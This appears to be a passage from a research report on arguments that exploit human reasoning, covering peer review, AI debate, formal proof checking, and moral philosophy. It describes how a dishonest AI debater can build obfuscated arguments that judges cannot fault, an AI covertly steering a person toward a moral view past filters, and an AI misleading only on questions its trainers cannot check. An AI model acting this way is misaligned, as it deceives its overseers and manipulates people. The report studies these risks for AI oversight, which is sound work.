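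Passing a spot check is also weak evidence that the rest of the argument is correct. A reader who checks 50 of the 1,000 steps and finds no errors should raise their confidence in the whole argument only from 37% to 39%, because the other 950 steps are as likely to contain an error as before.

The table assumes that anyone who reads the flawed step will recognise it. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They put nine major errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found, on average, between 2.6 and 3.0 errors per paper, or roughly 30%, and training made little difference. In an earlier experiment at another medical journal, William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers an invented paper, and 68% failed to notice that its results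 did not support its conclusions.

If every reviewer had an independent 30% chance of spotting any given error, nine reviewers would find it 96% of the time. But some errors are harder to see than others. If 60% of reviewers can spot each error in one half and nobody can spot the rest, the average chance of spotting an error is still 30%, but a thousand reviewers would miss about as many errors as a dozen. Someone looking for an exploit would want the errors that nobody can spot.

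A single sentence can be enough to cause an error of that kind. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) gives an example from the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Fabien Savary. Exactly one of two statements about a hand of cards is true: "If there is a king, there is an ace" and "If there isn't a king, there is an ace". Nearly everyone concludes that there is an ace, but there can't be. One of the statements is false, and an "if" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So there is no ace, whichever statement is false.

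The same article describes the "lying machine", a program that Clark built around 2010 to construct arguments out of such illusions. In one of his experiments, people solved some problems where intuition gives the right answer and others where it misleads. Their accuracy on the two kinds differed by 22 percentage points when they worked alone and by 68 when they read the machine's arguments. In another experiment, people saw the machine's fallacious argument next to a valid argument for the right answer, and tended to prefer the fallacious one. They were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

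This seems to conflict with Trouche and colleagues' puzzle experiments, where an unsound argument persuaded almost nobody who had the right answer. The difference may be that the machine built its arguments around mistakes people were already inclined to make. Clark's participants also judged the arguments alone and could not ask anyone to explain the valid one. The experiments show that readers can miss an error after giving an argument their full attention for a few minutes, but not that they would still miss it after an hour of working through the problem with a patient friend and a pack of cards.

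### Obfuscated arguments

An argument is obfuscated when people know or suspect that it is flawed but nobody can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In their tests, people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

The researchers had already found and countered several dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters shifted the meaning of ambiguous statements, the researchers let opponents question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy did not know what had been said since, so it could not tell which meaning would be convenient. But the researchers had no way to counter obfuscated arguments, and they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

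Their recipe starts with an answer the debater must defend, true or not. The debater looks for a claim that would support the answer and that an honest person might make. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from this claim to the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then be nearly certain that the argument contains a falsehood without knowing where it is.

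The opponent doesn't know where the mistake is either, and can say only that there must be one. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The judge sees a long argument that one person thinks is probably fine and another thinks probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will be correct every time if the argument is sound, and almost every time if it is flawed.

Large numbers illustrate this clearly. A computer can multiply two enormous primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Quick tests can still show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Suppose both debaters have run such a test and know that a certain enormous number is not prime. One of them claims that it is, divides all the smaller numbers that might be factors into a thousand ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The other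 knows that this is false for at least one range, but has no practical way to find out which. If they guess, they will almost certainly pick a range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor. They worry more about ordinary subjects, where sound and flawed arguments look alike. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. When they wrote out two honest physics arguments, less than half of each argument took about 30 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a detail to reach the right verdict.

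One reason for the length is that experts take shortcuts they can't easily pass on. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may see at once that an answer is wrong, but need many pages to show it to someone without that experience. The gap could be far wider for AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own version of a computation is short, the version people can judge may be too long for the AI to write out.

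It is often easy to show others a flaw in an argument, even when finding it may have taken a great deal of work. For example, once someone has found the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and indicate whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that claim down the same way, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

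A simplified round shows how this helps. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its claims to be true. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance, because it estimates that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover picks a claim and challenges the 90% as too low. The prover gains 0.1, the distance between 90% and 100%, if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false.

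If one of the ten claims really is false and the prover doesn't know which, its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten claims are true, the prover gains 0.1 whichever one it picks. An honest prover can therefore gain from an estimator that is too suspicious, while a dishonest prover can't gain from one whose suspicion is justified. If a dishonest prover knew which claim was false, it could gain by saying that the claim's probability was too high, but that would reveal the flaw.

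The honest prover gains less as the argument becomes more delicate. With 1,000 claims instead of ten, the estimator could give each one a 99.9% chance of being right and still reject the conclusion, leaving the prover only 0.001 to gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how delicate an argument is with a number, ρ. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 claims has a ρ of 1,000.

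Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so each would need a 25% chance of being wrong for the conclusion to be in serious doubt. In that case ρ is 4. For an argument with three levels of smaller claims, the theory guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Training a system on a reward that small would take a very large number of debates.

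Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that ρ is low. They also prove that, whatever a dishonest prover does, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. This second result holds even when the argument is unstable and full of claims that neither side can settle.

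These results have several limits. The rules reject every unstable argument, including true ones, because they provide no way to separate the true from the false. The guarantee against dishonesty covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The computation the estimator needs grows by a factor of eight with each extra claim considered at once, so the prover can use only a few claims at a time. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to make one, because its procedure requires the right answers in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether ordinary training would produce a similar estimator.

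The final step matters most for exploits, when the method relies on people to judge the simplest claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. If everyone gets the card question wrong, a prover could win by steering the debate towards a similar claim.

The paper is also an example of the problem it studies. An earlier preprint had an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

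### Errors in mathematics

Mathematics offers nearly the best conditions for checking an argument. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, train for years to find gaps in one, and gain prestige by finding them. A single sound objection is enough to show that a proof fails.

In 1879 the English barrister and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method failed. In one step, Kempe frees a colour for a region by swapping colours in two parts of the map. Either swap works alone, but making the first can stop the second from working.

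Nobody meant to deceive anyone, and the conclusion, that four colours are enough for any map, was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. But mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years, so their acceptance can't have depended on its being sound. The case is also reassuring in some ways, because the error did come to light, a single map was enough to show it, and Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. Still, few people had a reason to keep looking for a flaw in the proof of something they believed.

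### What formal checking changes

Appel and Haken's proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer program could verify in full. Mathematicians now often use a system called Lean for this. They write the proof in Lean's language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The proof's length and elegance don't affect the program's accuracy. Checking the 1,000-step argument this way reduces the chance of a hidden gap from 63% to nearly zero.

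A reader then only has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

A much larger release showed how much faster AI can produce claims than experts can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas experts often need months or years to review a major result. Even at one month per manuscript, a single expert would need about 60 years to review them all.

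The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction that failed with it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI credited an internal audit with catching the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while other reports credited outside experts.

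Three withdrawals out of 722 is only a lower limit on the error rate, because nobody had yet read most of the manuscripts closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field and found that only one had a formal proof. Some were hard to follow even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician wrote that a senior colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

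At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expected some of those without a Lean proof to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

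The failures matter because publishing only the proofs that look right also selects for flawed proofs that look right. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 350 of them, and on 1% of the other 3,650 it wrote a flawed proof that the company's checks missed. About 37 of the 387 published results would be false, nearly one in ten, even though the checks had caught 99% of the failures. The more problems a system attempts for each one it solves, the larger the share of wrong proofs among those that pass the checks.

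Formal checking removes most of this danger, and it is becoming faster. OpenAI said in September that its model had spent 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But a human still has to check that the formal proof matches the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. Anyone who trusted the paper because of the code would have been relying on a check of a different proof.

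A formal statement can also mislead. Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for programmers. A theorem about ratios could therefore be formally correct but partly meaningless, and only a reader who knew the convention would notice. This resembles paltering, since the reader could be misled even though every line is true.

OpenAI has tried to have experts read some of its later results. In late October it announced a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and asked a group that included the scientists who had proposed the limit to examine and explain the disproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It also announced a result about the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee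 of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

All this works because mathematical claims can be stated exactly. Most arguments about history, policy or ethics can't be written in Lean until people settle the questions they disagree about.

### Staying unmoved

Listeners can also defend themselves by keeping their opinion even when they can't say what is wrong with an argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues for this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of believing a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people.

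Alexander's main example is his own reading of eccentric theories of ancient history. Each book convinced him, then a rebuttal did, and then a reply to the rebuttal did. After reading several such authors whose theories contradicted one another, he stopped trusting these reactions and decided to trust the archaeologists. If five incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four of them are false, so in this subject being convinced is very weak evidence that a theory is true.

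The reasoning fits Bayes' rule. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then meets an argument for it that they can't fault. If they would meet such an argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, they should raise their estimate to 25%. If clever people can produce one for 90% of false claims as well, the estimate should stay at 10%. So as an advocate gets better at defending any claim, true or false, a listener who knows this has less reason to be persuaded.

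The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For him, being open-minded towards an argument includes being willing to lose confidence in your view if you find each step compelling and can't find a flaw. He argues that people can sometimes know that an argument is misleading even then, and that in such cases they shouldn't be open-minded towards it. For example, many people who can't say what is wrong with Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still know that they can walk across a room. Fantl also thinks that listening with a closed mind can be unfair to a speaker who believes you might be persuaded, so it is sometimes better not to engage.

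A listener can consistently accept every step of a long argument and still reject its conclusion. Someone who thinks the conclusion is 90% likely to be false must think the argument is at least 90% likely to fail somewhere, but over 20 steps that can mean as little as a 4.5% doubt about each. The estimator in prover-estimator debate spreads its doubt across steps in the same way. If the argument has only three steps, the listener must give at least one of them at least a 30% chance of being wrong, and should be able to say which. It is therefore easier to justify remaining unconvinced by a long argument than by a short one.

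One objection is that the policy also blocks arguments for true and important conclusions. In 1750, a slave owner who couldn't answer an argument against slavery could have dismissed it on the grounds that clever people can argue for anything. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 arguments for startling conclusions are sound, and that people can't find flaws in those 20 or in 60 of the unsound ones. Ignoring all 80 avoids 60 mistakes but misses 20 discoveries. If missing a discovery does more than three times as much harm as accepting a falsehood, ignoring all 80 does more harm than accepting them all.

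Alexander limits the policy for this reason. He still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and distrusts it mainly when he meets carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about. That works for an individual because there are archaeologists to defer to. If everyone refused to be moved by arguments, nobody would find out which of the 80 are sound.

People could instead treat an argument that nobody can fault as a reason to investigate, but not yet to act. They might ask for a second line of evidence that doesn't share steps with the first, which would make the case more stable, or for a prediction they could test. But the slave owner could have followed this approach and kept investigating for the rest of his life without acting.

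The policy also protects whichever belief a person accepted first. Someone who has already accepted an exploitative argument can use the policy to reject the correction, and will feel just as prudent as someone who uses it to reject the exploitative argument.

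## Ethical and philosophical questions with no independent check

Refusing to be moved by arguments protects true and false beliefs equally, so people need some way to tell which of their beliefs are true. They can settle the Monty Hall puzzle by playing the game repeatedly, and a program can check a formal proof. But no experiment could show whether a huge population of barely happy people is better than a small, very happy one. People can check a moral argument's factual premises and look for contradictions. After that, they have only further arguments and their own sense of which arguments are good, and an argument that exploits human reasoning may have distorted that sense.

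In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may think of its effect as brainwashing, but can predict that they would think of it as insight after reading the book. Readers would say they had learned something whether or not they had.

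*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that highly persuasive AI could weaken people's justification for any belief they formed through argument, unless the AI is also reliably truthful. Even if the belief is true, they would have a new reason to distrust how they reached it. A scientist can test such a belief by experiment, but it is much less clear how a moral philosopher could check one.

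### An attack in the form of a conversation

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a future with powerful AI in which automated systems read most messages before a person does and explain what effect the sender intends. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked how these systems would handle an attack in which someone tells their AI to talk to Christiano for as long as it takes to make him adopt a certain moral theory and spread it to his friends. The AI would have to avoid alerting the systems, but it could write just what a thoughtful friend might write.

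Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as producing one. If the attacker's AI picks the message most likely to mislead him, an equally capable AI on his side can predict that effect and explain the possible error.

Dai answered that the error might be philosophical, and that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect it. To detect it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody knows that yet. The attacker doesn't need to know this, because it can predict what will convince someone without knowing whether it is true.

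Christiano's best reply is that the defender may not have to find the error. He imagines an attacker who drafts several natural remarks and sends whichever one moves Christiano furthest towards some conclusion. Each remark looks innocent by itself, but after a few, Christiano's AI would notice that they all push him towards the same conclusion.

Suppose that natural remarks move a listener up or down at random, typically by one point. After 25 remarks, an honest friend would typically have moved them about five points in either direction. An attacker who always sent the most persuasive of four drafts would have moved them about 26 points towards the chosen conclusion, which is far too much to be luck. However, a friend who had good reasons for the conclusion might also move them 26 points. Christiano acknowledges that the defending AI may be unable to tell a biased selection from a strong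 case, because it can't see the drafts the attacker rejected. He thinks this can happen mainly when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the listener and their AI don't. That situation may be common in philosophy, since people discuss it partly to hear considerations they haven't thought of.

Dai also worried about filters that treat unexpected changes of mind as a sign of manipulation. Your AI might warn you that telling a friend what you now believe will make the friend's AI suspicious of you. Which moral ideas spread would then depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think.

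Christiano would rather postpone hard moral questions until AI systems have brought people safely through the most dangerous period. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat arguments from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He was more worried that people would keep arguing online without this protection. In another discussion, Dai and Christiano guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai guessed more than half, while Christiano guessed perhaps 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid.

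### Choosing how to reflect

One way to exclude manipulators is to ask what people would conclude if they could think in safety. Dai once suggested building an AI to act on the conclusions of idealised people, such as simulated humans living together in a familiar virtual world that no powerful outsider can reach. A critic objected that such sheltered people might judge badly. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Christiano replied that idealised people can choose any experience they think would improve their views. Dai added that, unlike real people, they could wait until they were ready for it.

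But they would still have to judge which experiences improve their views. Carlsmith's altruist faces this problem with the novel. Refusing to read it might mean missing an insight, but anyone who reads it will approve of the result.

Carlsmith's essay is about the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view needs a procedure for idealising people, and he finds problems with every way of choosing one. Someone given complete information would need a mind so much larger than a human's that the original person might not be able to understand its values. The order in which it learned things might also affect what it ended up valuing. Another option is to use whatever procedure the person favours now, but people can be undecided or mistaken about that too. Using the procedure they would favour after being idealised makes the definition circular,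 and a procedure that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could easily leave them approving of it.

We can tell a good clock from a bad one because the time doesn't depend on what the clock shows. But if idealised reflection determines what is valuable, there is no separate fact for it to get right. It may then be partly undetermined whether a moral argument has exploited someone or helped them see what they value.

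Carlsmith still thinks we can make mistakes, even if different procedures disagree about a lot. Hardly any of them would lead him to spend his life eating as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake by practically any standard he could accept. By the same reasoning, we could be suspicious of a conclusion that someone reached by one route but would reject after nearly any other route they trust. That wouldn't settle cases where the trusted routes themselves lead to different conclusions. In those cases, Carlsmith thinks our idealised selves can advise us, but we have to choose which of them to listen to.

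### Training on philosophers' approval

Many people could encounter an exploit even if nobody intended to mislead them. Suppose a company wants its AI to be good at moral philosophy, so it asks philosophers to rate the AI's arguments and trains the AI to earn higher ratings. The AI will learn to write arguments that convince philosophers, which may not be correct.

Suppose each rating is the sum of an argument's soundness and its superficial appeal, which vary independently and by the same amount. The highest-rated of a thousand arguments would then typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on both. If appeal varied twice as much as soundness, the highest-rated argument would be 2.9 standard deviations above average on appeal but only 1.4 on soundness. Ratings therefore select for better arguments, but someone who sees only the winner can't tell how much of its rating came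 from soundness.

Experts' ratings can also contain shared errors, as the effect of order on philosophers' judgments suggests. In politics, the methods that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate, according to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre España. That loss was visible because fact-checkers could test the claims, but a similar loss in moral philosophy might go unnoticed.

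A 2026 proposal aims to train an AI to be good at finding correct answers without making it more persuasive. The AI would be penalised when raters approved of its argument for something provably false. Its author doubts that the method would work and isn't sure that it would make AI safer. The method depends on what the AI learns from questions with known answers carrying over to questions without them. The AI might instead learn to recognise which questions its trainers can check, and avoid misleading people only on those.

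The same author had earlier considered having AI do moral philosophy by writing proofs. That would keep raters' taste out of the process, but it works only for some questions. A proof can show that several attractive principles contradict one another, but not which of them to give up.

### Helping people do philosophy, or handing it over

Dai's preferred solution, which he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism", is for AI to support people's philosophical reasoning and correct their errors. The AI would need a true theory of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai wants to pause AI development, probably for decades, to find one.

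One critic replied that many people would judge such a theory by whether it contradicted what they already believed. Changing their minds might take persuasion that would work equally well for a false theory. Dai hopes the conflicts with existing beliefs would become clear only after a lot of further work, when people had already accepted the theory for other reasons. But if people accept a theory before they can see its implications, their acceptance is weak evidence that they would endorse them.

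Another commenter doubted that a good theory exists. Dai agreed that there might not be one, but thought this would be very strange, because then there might be no agreed way to judge arguments even about the foundations of mathematics. He hoped that if research failed, it would at least explain why. Getting started is also a problem, because people would have to judge the theory with the same reasoning it is supposed to correct.

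Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that more time to think won't be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. One flaw he lists is that plausible philosophical arguments easily lead people astray, and he gives Ayn Rand's Objectivism and dialectical materialism as examples. Toby Ord replied that he sees Dai's proposal and the long reflection as parts of the same thing. But Ord proposes that humanity secure lasting safety before it reflects, and Dai doubts that it can. Until people have largely corrected their flaws, they might settle on a bad idea or stop reflecting too soon out of overconfidence.

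In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from human error. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, and people often ignore moral conclusions that would be inconvenient. For example, if an AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was a serious problem, most would probably do nothing. Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks that most high-stakes decisions should eventually be made by AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. Such AIs could be wiser and more virtuous than people and decide faster.

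Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy and won't make their current values permanent. He would also have people see how the AIs handle less important decisions and, ideally, keep a legal way to take back control. He warns that following an AI wherever its reflection leads could be disastrous. However, one of his suggested checks on philosophical ability is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and a system that had learned to convince philosophers would pass that check. An AI that changes its values in response to arguments could also fall for an exploit, and the consequences would be more serious if it made most of the important decisions.

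Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans overrule a superior AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. We know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but someone who doubts an AI's moral judgment has no similar record of results to check.

### A moral argument to test

The following three tests are this report's own, though parts of them have precedents. They might show that an argument's success in persuading people is poor evidence for its moral conclusion, but they can't show whether that conclusion is true.

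One example is an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1984. It starts with 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. Adding another 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each harms nobody, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it doesn't seem to make the world worse. Next, everyone's welfare is set to 60. This raises both total and average welfare and makes everyone equal, so it seems to be an improvement.

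If the process repeats, with each round doubling the population and lowering everyone's welfare by 40%, then after nine rounds there are about 5 trillion people with a welfare of 1. If every round improves the world, the last world is better than the first. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers still disagree about whether to accept it.

A lot could depend on which ethical view is right. Bentham's Bulldog compares the view that only total welfare matters with the view that adding a happy person is good only if their welfare is above some positive threshold. The second view's best world might have only about 1% of the value achievable on the first view, while the first view's best world might be worse than nothing on the second.

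### Whether the same method can argue the opposite

Parfit's argument reaches its conclusion through a series of changes, each of which seems acceptable on some attractive principle. The same method also works in reverse, starting from 5 trillion people at a welfare of 1. If only half as many people had existed, each with a welfare two-thirds higher, nobody would suffer from never having existed, and everyone who did exist would be better off. Nine such changes lead back to about 10 billion people at a welfare of about 100, and further changes lead towards a world with one ecstatic person.

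At least one of the principles must therefore be wrong. The method can make either conclusion look carefully reasoned, so a reader's finding every step plausible is weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

Researchers could measure this by giving equally skilled persuaders equal time to argue for each conclusion and randomly assigning listeners to one side. Suppose 60% of listeners accept the larger population after hearing the case for it, and 55% accept the smaller one after hearing the opposite case. Then between 15% and 55% of people would have accepted whichever conclusion they heard an argument for, so they learn nothing about the question from being convinced.

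Carlsmith, who credits the researcher Carl Shulman for discussion of the idea, considers a similar test for whole methods of persuasion. Under this test, a speaker's ability to convince you of anything counts against the speaker's influence. But if people had grown up in a different town, they would have become attached to that one instead, and few would call attachment to a home town a mistake.

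This test would miss an exploit that works for only one conclusion. Carlsmith worries that some ideas might compel people because of their specific content, so that no other message could be substituted. The case for the opposite conclusion would then fail to persuade, and the exploit would look like the better argument. A tie doesn't prove that either argument is an exploit, because honest advocates on both sides of a hard question may be equally convincing.

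### Whether the argument survives an explanation of its appeal

Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who is passionate about a cause. If she learned that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend, she would give it up. We can likewise ask whether people would still accept Parfit's argument if they understood why it had persuaded them.

One possible explanation is that readers can follow the argument without ever comparing the first world directly with the last. They think about whether the newcomers' lives are worth living when the argument adds people, and about equality when it evens out welfare. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that what matters in a comparison can depend on which worlds we are comparing. If so, each world in a series could be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

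Researchers could give this explanation to half of the people who had accepted the argument, and an unrelated text of the same length to the rest. If far more of the first group changed their minds, the argument was probably persuasive partly because of how it divided up the comparison. Few people would change their minds about Euclid's proof about primes after a similar explanation, because explaining why it is convincing largely means explaining why it is true.

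However, people's dislike of the conclusion can also be explained. Nobody can picture 5 trillion lives, so they may picture one dreary life and react to that. In a discussion with Dai, one commenter defended gut feelings as a safety check on grand theories, such as a theory that justifies killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that our instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and are unreliable outside it. Populations of trillions are far outside that range. A writer could push readers either way by explaining only the argument's appeal or only the dislike of its conclusion, so a fair test would have to explain both.

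The explanation is itself an argument, and it could be wrong or even an exploit. A good argument could also fail the test, because Betty's cause may be worth supporting whatever first drew her to it. Some errors also persist after people understand them. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers who knew that wording affects choices were no less affected by it.

### Whether separate groups reach the same conclusion

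Groups that have never been in contact can't pass mistakes to one another, so agreement between them should be better evidence than agreement within one population. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that before governments hand over power, they might require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking that the systems hadn't colluded.

Suppose the Repugnant Conclusion has an even chance of being right, and five groups consider it separately. Each group has an 80% chance of accepting it if it is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If all five accept it and their errors are independent, the probability that it is right rises to about 99.9%. But if there is also a 10% chance that some shared human weakness makes every group accept it whether or not it is right, the probability rises to only about 80%.

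More groups would not help. If 20 groups all accepted the conclusion, the probability would fall to about 52%. Even if the conclusion were right, ordinary reasoning would usually leave about four of the 20 groups unconvinced. Complete agreement would therefore suggest that the argument exploits a weakness the groups share, as the red rod exploits an instinct shared by gull chicks from separate incubators.

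The groups could still learn something by comparing reasons. If they reached the same conclusion through different arguments, a weakness for one argument couldn't explain their agreement, though a weakness for the conclusion itself still could. Disagreement would be hard to interpret too, because on Carlsmith's account, groups might reflect well and still end up with different values after reading different books or having different experiences.

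In practice, separate groups would be hard to find. Most people who have thought carefully about the Repugnant Conclusion learned about it from Parfit or his readers. AI could make independence even rarer. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna warns that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the arguments a society uses to discuss moral and political questions.

Separation also keeps the groups from correcting one another's errors. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that moral progress has come largely from such correction between people with different blind spots. To keep some of that benefit, the groups could write down their conclusions and reasons while still apart, then meet to discuss them.
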